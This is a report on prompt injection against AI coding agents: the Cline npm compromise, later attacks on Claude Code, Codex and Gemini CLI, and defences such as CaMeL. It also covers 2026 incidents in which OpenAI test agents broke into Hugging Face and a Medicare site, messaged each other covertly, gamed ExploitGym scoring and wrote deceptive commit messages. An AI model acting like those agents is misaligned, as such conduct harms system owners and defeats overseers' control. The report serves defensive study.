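Cline's evidence that no other tampered software was released is stronger for npm than for the editor extensions. For npm, the company downloaded every package from the original period of exposure and compared it file by file with the source code. For the extensions, it checked that each published version matched a tagged version in the repository and an authorised run of the publishing job. A run with altered dependencies would also have passed this check, because the run itself would have been authorised. No one has reported a tampered extension, and the nightly runs that looked suspicious had failed.

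### What exposed the release

The program file in version 2.3.0 was byte-for-byte identical to the one in the previous release. Only the file that describes the package to npm had changed. It had a new version number and an added line that made npm install another program, OpenClaw, after installing Cline. A developer who inspected Cline's program file, or compared its checksum with the previous one, would have found nothing wrong.

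*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity noticed the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after it appeared. Its monitoring system detected the added line and two oddities in how the package had reached npm. The package came from Cline's ordinary npm account, whereas earlier releases had come from an automated job on GitHub. The package also lacked the signed record that links a package to its source code and the job that built it.

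StepSecurity, which sells this kind of monitoring, reported the detection time itself. The oddities are easier to confirm. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026), an analysis from the competing firm Endor Labs, reproduces npm's data for 2.3.0 and a nightly version side by side. Only the nightly version has the signed record.

It is less clear how long Cline had been signing its releases. Likhith says all earlier legitimate versions came through the automated route. Rizwan writes that versions from 2.4.0 on "now" include the records, and on 11 February Cline told Khan that authorised company accounts had published all 41 npm versions it had checked. Plate's comparison shows only that the signed route existed by mid-February. It also shows why that route didn't keep the intruder out. Cline had apparently left the older method switched on, so anyone with a valid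 token could still publish. The npm documentation strongly recommends restricting that method once the signed route is in place, and Cline has since done so.

The missing record was a useful warning because the intruder had published from outside the pipeline. If Khan's analysis is right, an intruder could also have run code inside the nightly job. A package published from there might well have had a genuine record that named the right repository and job but did not mention altered dependencies. Jia Tan's signature on the backdoored xz archives was also genuine.

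A quick warning also did little to protect people installing Cline that day. The company published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 19:23 UTC and deprecated 2.3.0 seven minutes later, almost eight hours after StepSecurity's system had flagged it. Likhith recommends that projects wait a couple of days before adopting any new release, since most attacks of this type come to light within 24 hours. Plate would like npm and similar tools to refuse a new version that lacks a signed record when earlier versions had one. Developers can hardly check this by hand, because a typical project pulls in hundreds or thousands of packages indirectly.

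### How much harm it did

StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0. The headline that LWN passed on reported these as 4,000 compromised machines, but some downloads may come from automated builds, and one machine may download a package several times. The downloads were probably ordinary traffic, since Plate gives 418,545 downloads of Cline for the 30 days up to 17 February, or about 4,650 per eight hours on average. Some downloads of version 2.3.0 did lead to OpenClaw installations. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* quotes Microsoft's threat researchers, who saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in these installations that day.

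Security firms disagree about how dangerous this was. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source agent that can run commands and read files on its user's machine. Likhith calls OpenClaw a persistent foothold for an attacker because it sets up a background service that survives a restart. Plate says the Cline package installed OpenClaw without installing or starting that service, and he thinks the incident looks more like a prank than a serious attack. One LWN reader says OpenClaw does nothing until someone connects it to a language model, which the added line did not do. The official advisory, OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), rates the severity as low.

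Plate's account of what happened in February is more specific and seems more reliable. But an agent on a developer's machine can be useful to an attacker. Snyk notes that in August 2025, malicious versions of the Nx packages ran coding agents that developers had already installed, turning off the agents' safety prompts and using them to look for credentials. Whoever published 2.3.0 could also have added a line that installed any other software.

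### Whether the attack was new

Khan writes that none of the components was new and that the danger came from combining them, and Rizwan and Snyk agree. The combination also had a close precedent. In December 2024, attackers used a badly configured GitHub job to get code into the build pipeline of Ultralytics, an AI software project, and then published malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python code. Snyk sees the same structure in the Cline case, except that the attacker could start with a sentence instead of code.

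If Cline had used a simple script instead of an agent, and the script had carelessly pasted each issue title into a command, a stranger could have run commands in much the same way. But programmers can repair such a script much as they prevent SQL injection, and David C points out that this remedy has no equivalent for language models. Snyk advises projects never to place text from strangers directly in an agent's prompt. An agent that answers issues still has to read them, though, and the text has the same effect if it arrives through a tool.

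Using an agent also gave the maintainers a reason to grant permissions that the job hardly needed. A script that sorts issues applies labels and perhaps posts a standard reply, and maintainers would not normally let it run arbitrary commands. Khan says that Cline's agent needed only to read files and use a few GitHub commands. If it had been limited to these, the issue title could still have made it post a misleading answer, but not install a package.

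Rizwan concludes that giving an agent a command line and untrusted input is equivalent to giving every GitHub user a command line, which is blunter than Snyk's advice and probably more useful. Wiz tells projects to assume that an injection will succeed if an attacker controls the input, and to limit who can supply input and how much damage can follow. Most of the ways to do this, like the components of the attack, are not new. Cline could have kept the cache out of its nightly job or used separate credentials for nightly versions. Either would have stopped a stranger who compromised the triage job from reaching the credentials for finished releases.

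### Later findings, June to August 2026

The following summer, three groups of researchers published demonstrations of related attacks on coding agents. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) of 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for AI security research, built a project that would not start until the user ran a setup command. When a developer asked Claude Code to get the project working, the agent ran the command given in the error message, which gave the researchers control of the machine. The setup script fetched the harmful instruction from an internet address record rather than from the repository. An attacker can change that record at any time without making a commit.

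Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* repeats 0DIN's claim that such a repository contains no malicious code, which is true only in a narrow sense. The script openly contains a line that runs whatever the record returns, and a careful reviewer would object to it. A developer who followed the setup notes by hand would have been exposed to the same attack. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show the user everything a setup command will run, including anything it fetches. Their post mentions no response from Anthropic.

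In July, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov demonstrated an attack on agents that check other people's code for security flaws. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes how they added files to a copy of geopy, an open-source Python library, and asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to test its security. The documentation recommended a checking script, which started a harmful program. Both agents ran in modes where a classifier approves commands it labels safe, so the user doesn't have to. The attack worked with four models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The researchers say they repeated it "numerous times" but give no success rate.

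In some runs Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match the source code supplied with it, which is a basic check of software's origin, but executed it anyway. Khlaaf and Milanov conclude that no agent should both read untrusted material and be able to run arbitrary code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* quotes a partial objection from Eljan Mahammadli of the firm Polygraf AI. He agrees that better training won't remove the weakness, but he blames combining untrusted data, command execution and sensitive systems in one process, and thinks that agents can still help defenders if these are kept separate. The attack fell outside both vendors' policies for reporting security flaws. The researchers contacted both companies anyway, and their brief records no reply.

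Coding agents can be attacked even in their default configuration, so vendors cannot blame the problem only on customers who, like Cline, choose risky settings. At the Black Hat conference in August, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. He had tested each attack in the vendor's own GitHub repository with the default configuration. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, summarises the common fault: one part of the product marks something as safe, and a later part relies on this mark while doing something more powerful.

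Anthropic patched Claude Code three times in about three months, and each time Meged found another way through. An attendee's notes on the talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, add that Anthropic at first considered one of the flaws outside its threat model. In the last attack, the agent requested files from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and that Claude Code could visit without asking. The site's public download counts showed which files the agent had requested, and those files spelled out a secret. EchoLeak's data also left through an approved site. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) records a fix in version 2.1.163 and, as of 23 June, no known exploitation. Anthropic's advisory, which GitLab reproduces, says that users with automatic updates already have the fix.

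Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Google then changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when no user is present, even though this broke existing set-ups. OpenAI's repository had run Codex twice in the same folder, so a stranger's text could make the first run leave instructions for the second, which had more permissions. OpenAI separated the two jobs and now describes the instruction file as untrusted input. Witts reports that the vendors have patched all the flaws. But part of OpenAI's fix was to change a workflow in its own repository, and Underhill warns that other organisations with similar workflows may still be exposed.

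## CaMeL: an agent design whose actions can be checked in advance

In Microsoft's Copilot and in Cline's triage agent, the model that read strangers' text also chose what to do next. CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", gives these two jobs to different models. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) presents the design. One model writes a short program before the agent opens any file or email, and ordinary software then runs it. A person can read the program before it runs, as with the ten-line invoice script.

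Many earlier defences tried to make the model itself ignore planted instructions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. In coding tasks, attackers who adapted their text succeeded in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred.

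### Two models, an interpreter and a policy

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the four parts of the design:

1. The planner is a model that receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the contents of an email, file or web page.
2. The reader is a model that receives untrusted text and a question about it, and returns a value in a fixed form, such as an email address. It has no tools. (CaMeL's authors call the two models "privileged" and "quarantined".)
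3. The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program and makes the tool calls. It labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and a value computed from other values carries their history with it.
4. A policy is a short Python function that the interpreter runs before a tool call. It looks at the tool, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

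CaMeL's authors call the labels capabilities. They describe data, whereas Hardy's capability was a key that let its holder use a file.

The planner and the reader come from a design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The interpreter's labels fix a flaw in that design, which one of the paper's examples illustrates.

### Sending Bob a document

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, reproduces the example. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he asked for in their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the document. In simplified form, the planner might write:

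```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", notes, Email)
name     = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes, Text)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, subject="Your document",
           attachment=document)
```

Only the last instruction sends anything, and it sends one email. Text in the notes cannot add a second email, because the planner finished the program before the agent opened the notes. The same argument applied to the invoice script, but that script had the accounts address written into it, while here the recipient is whatever the reader finds in the notes.

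Suppose that the user, Ana, Bob and a visitor attended the meeting, and that all four can edit the notes. The document is a draft that the user has shared with Ana and Bob. The labels would then be roughly these:

| Value | Sources | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | The notes file, which all four can edit | All four |
| `address` | The notes, through the reader | All four |
| `name` | The notes, through the reader | All four |
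| `document` | The user's files, and the notes, which supplied its name | The user, Ana and Bob |

Now the visitor replaces Bob's address in the notes with one of their own. The planner writes the same program as before, but the reader returns the visitor's address. Willison's original design would send the email, whereas a policy in CaMeL can require that the recipient be allowed to read the attachment. The visitor is not, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

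A stricter policy would accept only addresses from a trusted source, such as the user's address book. It would stop the visitor even if the document were public, but it would also block the email to Bob's real address if that address came from the notes.

Even the first policy works smoothly here only because Bob already had access to the draft. People often ask for a document because they can't open it. If Bob had asked for that reason, his real address would also fail the check, and the user would be asked the same question whether or not anyone had changed the notes.

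### What the design guarantees

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this to mean that an agent can only follow a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as its tool descriptions. What the agent reads can determine which of the plan's branches it takes, but cannot add a new branch.

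In the first invoice agent, the recipient was f(p, m₁, …, mₖ, r), so any email mᵢ could influence it. In CaMeL, the planner's program is g(p, r), which doesn't depend on the emails. The program only handles emails as values when it runs, so someone can list every kind of action it contains before the agent reads any emails.

CaMeL also checks its policies at each tool call. This second guarantee is only as reliable as the policies and the labels. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent may take with it. A policy can specify those actions, but somebody has to write it and keep it up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such rules through himself.

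Neither guarantee ensures that the data is true. The visitor could leave Bob's address unchanged and write that Bob had asked for a different draft. If Bob is allowed to read that draft, every check passes and he gets the wrong document. The planner can also misinterpret the request, even without an attacker.

Users sometimes ask an agent to follow the instructions in a document. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies switched off on a task that required reading a file and following its instructions. In two runs, the planner wrote a loop with a branch for each available tool, and a planted instruction then determined which branch ran. The program contained every action the attacker needed, so the fixed plan no longer restricted anything.

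The labels can also be wrong. If the user pastes a stranger's text into the request, CaMeL treats that text as trusted. Garby and colleagues found that when a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, CaMeL's interpreter treats the result as trusted.

Secrets can leak through side channels, meaning through what a program does instead of through the values it passes on. Garby and colleagues adapt a classic example, which in simplified form looks like this:

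```
small = True
rich = True
if balance > 10000:
    small = False
if small:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(to=stranger, body="rich")
```

CaMeL would block the email if the line that sends it were directly inside the conditional that tests the balance. But CaMeL raises a variable's label only when it runs a line that changes the variable. If the balance is high, the program skips the line `rich = False`, so `rich` keeps its public label and the email goes out. A stranger cannot simply tell the planner to write these lines, so the example shows a weakness in the labels more than a likely attack.

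CaMeL's retries after an error create a second leak. A secret can affect whether a policy blocks an attempt, and the retry loop runs outside the interpreter, where nothing tracks labels. Repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret one bit at a time.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers mostly measure such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and others published in 2024. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office with email and files. In the attacked versions, the data that the tools return contains planted instructions. Testers count how many user tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

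The main published result for CaMeL uses OpenAI's o3 model. Narisetty and colleagues report that, with this model, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and that no injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model (the attacks it is meant to stop). CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

Other figures are less favourable to CaMeL. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares CaMeL's published scores for the older model GPT-4o with its own tests of an undefended agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* includes a new run of CaMeL on the banking tasks, and *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, includes an adapted run on all four settings.

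| Test | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Tasks completed in comparison | Successful attacks on CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, under attack (Narisetty and colleagues) | 77% | 84% undefended | None within the threat model |
| GPT-4o, no attack (Bhagwatkar and colleagues) | 53.6% | 83.0% undefended | – |
| GPT-4o, under attack (Bhagwatkar and colleagues) | 54.5% | 50.0% undefended | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, banking, no attack (Garby and colleagues) | 37.5% | 66.7% with policies off | – |
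| Adapted run, under attack (*SecureClaw*) | 31.0% | 56.6% with SecureClaw | 0 of 629 |

How much the defence reduces task completion depends on the model and on how the tester sets up the policies. With GPT-4o and no attack, CaMeL's completion rate was about 29 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's. Under attack it was slightly higher, because planted instructions succeeded against the undefended agent in 58 per cent of cases and often stopped it from completing the user's task.

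The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they seem. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also got zero on AgentDojo by adding one model that strips suspicious text from tool results, and their agent completed 74 per cent of tasks when nobody attacked it. They conclude that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. But such a filter offers no guarantee against a better attack, whereas CaMeL's control-flow guarantee doesn't depend on recognising attacks.

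Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL also scores well because many attacks need an action that would never appear in a program for the user's task. This was true of 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, and the fixed plan generally stops these attacks without the labels and policies. Only the other 47 combinations test the labels and policies, which are also the part that makes CaMeL less useful. With the policies on, completed runs fell from 32 of 48 to 18 of 48. A few attacks succeeded with the policies off, and none did in the runs that finished with them on.

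Almost all these tests use attacks written before the defence existed. Narisetty and colleagues point out that twelve earlier defences had also been tested mainly this way, until attackers who knew how the defences worked broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against privilege rules. Progent reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and the adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6 per cent. However, they tried only one hand-written attack on a small model and did not test CaMeL.

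### What later designs add

CaMeL's policies run while the agent is already working. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It turns the program into a map of every point that a run could reach, and an existing tool called a model checker searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. One such rule is

AG(call_send_direct_msg → recipient_trusted).

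AG means "on every path, at every point", so the rule requires a trusted recipient for every direct message. A program that takes Bob's address from a chat channel would fail the check, so the agent would never open the channel. The checker also returns the path that broke the rule, which helps the planner write a better program.

CaMeLoT can express rules about a whole run, for example that the agent must eventually close every incident ticket it opens. It assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. It also can't check facts that emerge only during the run, such as whether a particular address belongs to someone who may read the draft, so CaMeL's own checks still have to cover those.

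To make the labels more reliable, Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori on an interpreter with machine-checked proofs about how information flows through it. The planner first tests and corrects its program on simulated data, so the corrections don't depend on the user's secrets. It can also declare in advance that the program may use certain untrusted data for a sensitive action. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 unattacked banking runs with its checks on, twice as many as CaMeL. Across three models, the attacker succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file. CaMeL's threat model excludes this kind of attack, and labels probably couldn't prevent it without forbidding the task.

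CaMeL's guarantee also doesn't extend to systems in which agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, with no policies set: an orchestrator that divided up the work, an agent that read a database of job applicants and an agent that sent messages. The user wanted a summary of the applicants sent to Julie on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to send a copy to an outside address. The orchestrator included the summary in its written request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the outside address, so the email went out even though each agent followed its own plan.

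Their remedy is a protocol that sends instructions and data between agents separately, so that the receiving planner sees only the instructions. On their multi-agent extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2 per cent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and in none with the new protocol. The agents completed fewer tasks with the protocol, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

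### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Microsoft researchers Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) separates tasks by whether one sequence of tool calls would work whatever the data contain. Sending Bob his document nearly meets this condition, since the steps are the same for any address and file name. But nobody can choose the steps for "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" before reading the list.

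Debugging is an extreme case. The agent reads a bug report, guesses at a cause, runs a command and looks at the output before deciding what to try next. If each step has five possible outcomes that call for different actions, a ten-step plan needs 5¹⁰ branches, or nearly ten million. In practice, the outcomes can't all be listed in advance, because an error message can contain anything.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner had to include steps in advance for login pages, cookie notices and failed clicks, so its programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls on AgentDojo. About half of each plan was fallbacks that went unused in a given run.

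The new design worked better than one might expect. It completed 31 of the 109 automatically scored tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence at the first attempt, and 62 if any of five attempts counted. Foerster and colleagues report the second result, 57 per cent, as their main figure, but achieving it in practice would require someone to know which of the five plans had worked.

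They also found a new attack, which they call branch steering. An advertiser can draw a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already has a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. The attacker adds no action to the plan, and a policy has little to check, because click coordinates can't be interpreted without the screen.

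CaMeL can fail completely on tasks that need more improvisation. *AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks involving GitHub, shopping and daily life. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL completed none of them with any model tried in *AgentDyn*'s own evaluation. No attack succeeded either, but that counts for little because the agent completed no tasks.

*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026), which favours fixed plans for most web tasks, warns against a compromise in which the agent starts with a fixed plan and returns to the ordinary loop when something unexpected happens. An attacker would only need to cause an error to return the agent to that loop, where injections could work again.

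Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, calls its planner again after each step but keeps untrusted results hidden in variables. When the planner needs information from them, a second model without tools can extract it in a restricted form, such as yes or no. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With those policies and OpenAI's o1 model, it completed 16 per cent more tasks than a basic agent. Calling the planner so often uses many tokens. In Foerster and colleagues' tests on computer screens, a version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many.

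For bug fixing, *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) reduces the untrusted report to a structured record. An otherwise ordinary coding agent then edits the code, working from this record and a proposed plan. *Twin Agent* (2026) uses a similar split, in which the agent that can change the repository never sees the issue. This split may protect against an instruction hidden in an issue, but the agent still sees the output of the commands it runs, and 0DIN's attack on Claude Code used an error message from the project itself.

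All these designs give up some generality. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper in which eleven researchers acknowledge that their patterns secure agents by preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks.

### Simpler limits: the Rule of Two, sandboxes and approval

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) needs no special interpreter. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

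- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but C also covers changes such as deleting a file or making a payment. An email assistant has all three properties. Meta suggests that it could read mail only from trusted senders, work without sensitive data, or have a person check each draft unless the recipient is trusted. An agent's permissions may also change during a session. For example, it could search the web first, then lose its external connection before it opens internal systems.

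A developer can apply this rule on paper in a few minutes if they know what the agent can reach, but that is easy to misjudge. Copilot might have seemed to lack C because the image request was an indirect route, and Cline's triage agent might have seemed to lack B because the shared cache was also indirect.

CaMeL can allow all three properties in one agent because the model that plans the actions never reads the untrusted input. Meta's rule applies to the agent as a whole, so one property has to be removed. For an agent that writes code on internal systems, Meta would remove A, the untrusted input, by filtering everything the agent reads according to who wrote it. That seems difficult for a project that depends on hundreds of packages by strangers.

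A sandbox is a restricted environment in which ordinary software controls which files, machines and websites a program can reach. Meta would run a web research agent in a browser sandbox without the user's logged-in sessions. Sandboxes suit debugging better than CaMeL does, because an agent in a sandbox can choose each command after seeing the last result. If the sandbox has no credentials and no network connection, a planted command can damage little more than a copy of the project. But many projects need the network to install their dependencies. The finished patch also has to leave the sandbox, and it may contain a weakness that a planted instruction introduced.

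When an agent needs all three properties, Meta calls for human approval of its actions or another reliable check. Meta and the Frontier Model Forum both admit that users may approve actions without checking them. Costa and colleagues add that attackers may persuade the user to agree. Even careful people make mistakes. Willison cites the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

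CaMeL also needs the user's approval when its policies don't determine whether an action is allowed. But its labels can make the question more specific than "Allow the agent to send an email?", which gives the user little to check. For example, if the question is "Send the private draft to this address, which came from notes that the visitor can edit?", the user has a reason to look up Bob's address.

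## The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents: working out afterwards what agents did

Designs such as CaMeL let people check an agent's plan before it runs. Most agents have no fixed plan, so people have to work out what an agent did from records afterwards. Two incidents in 2026, both involving OpenAI's agents, show how hard this can be. In June an agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. In July hundreds of agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

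The Hugging Face agents were being tested rather than serving a user. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that this was an internal test of their hacking skills, with reduced safeguards, and that an internal research model was mainly responsible for the incident. The Medicare agent was also internal and lacked the usual safeguards. We therefore can't infer from these incidents how often a customer's agent would behave this way, but anyone investigating one would have to rely on the same kinds of records.

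### How the incidents came to light

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI (2026) made this public the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, draws on an OpenAI conference talk to explain how the company found out. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked for some credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been.

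Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes one of them in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 4 July, agents overloaded an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and it failed. OpenAI paused a number of tests, replaced the server with a fresh copy on 6 July and approved new tests the next day. Replacing the server also erased the messages that agents had been leaving there for one another. By 8 July, new agents were leaving messages on the new server.

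The Medicare breach took longer to surface. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. The agent, which OpenAI had asked to research medical spending, broke into the site between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in Europe and America). By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, which it found while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

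On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses for public tips about security flaws. Nobody there noticed the email until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and the government announced it on 24 September.

### What each side knew about the Medicare breach

According to OpenAI's email, the agent made the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access.

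Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems had not detected the breach, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why. By 15 September the agency's security staff had confirmed that the flaw described in OpenAI's email existed. This showed that somebody could have got in that way, but not that OpenAI's agent had. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed the breach might never have come to light without its email. About 50 petabytes of data, or 50 million gigabytes, were under review.

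Public knowledge of the breach therefore depends largely on the logs of the company whose agent committed it. A complete log of the agent's tool calls would include everything the server sent back, including any patient's record the agent opened. OpenAI's finding of "no evidence" is strong if its log is complete and much weaker if parts are missing. One way to check the log is to look for the test file in the server's own logs. If they show that such a file was created at the same time, two independent sources agree on at least that event.

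Ministers' early statements also need careful reading. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Albanese as saying the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", which describes what it did after the site refused a request but doesn't explain why. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent's dealings with three other public bodies appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. According to the later timeline, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Both statements can be true, because a failed attempt discloses nothing, but an investigator who checks only which data left a server will miss such attempts.

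OpenAI had no clear duty to tell the government. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that they decide whether to give such notifications, and said they would welcome a legal requirement, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce a requirement in 2027.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face agents

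Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR read date from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI had investigated.

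OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also says it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this concern affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its findings.

METR had two main sources:

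- A copy of the main message board, the part of the package server where agents left messages for one another. It contained about 1.2 million relevant entries, mostly fragments of files. METR pieced these together into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and estimates that the rest contained a few thousand more.
- About 1,300 transcripts. Each records one agent's run, including its tool calls and its chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long.

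OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search can miss agents that used the board without attacking anyone. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a search for any agent that had used the board. Some of these were also in the first set.

To check this larger set, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent action that had produced each one. It concluded that agents in its set had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim. Even if METR had traced all 100, up to about 3 per cent of all messages could still have come from agents outside the set, at 95 per cent confidence. Many transcripts also have short gaps, so METR estimates that it covers a little over 90 per cent of agents' activity on the board. The agents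 also used other channels, which METR thinks carried only a small minority of their communication.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks can't be completed through the specified flaw. Agents given these tasks looked for another way to get a passing score.

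The agents soon worked out the codes that counted as proof of success, but did not simply submit them. They reasoned that a scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An investigator who saw only the agents' actions, without this reasoning, would have struggled to explain why they didn't just submit the codes.

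METR says the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" finding out how the scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers. Motive here means the goal that best explains what the agents wrote and did. But Fortune (2026), reporting on Hugging Face's own investigation in July, wrote that the agents were looking for answers to the test.

METR's interpretation seems better supported, because METR could read the agents' messages and reasoning as well as the traces of their actions. Many agents had already concluded that their task had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have helped them little. But the agents' aims differed. The agent that started the search for Hugging Face credentials was interested in a restricted dataset of runs from a similar test. A leading coordinator hoped, for reasons METR couldn't determine, that Hugging Face's systems might also run the programs that the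 agents were supposed to attack. The two explanations also overlap, since a record of someone else's test run may contain both answers and clues about scoring.

Three people could not read all this material in six days, so METR gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR's agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

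In another case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding and inaccurate commit message. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR checked samples of the analysts' work but expects that some errors remain, and it can't rule out that the analysts deliberately misled it. The account of the agents' motive depends on such judgements much more than the number of messages does.

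METR treats this as a narrow first investigation. The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

### What each kind of record can establish

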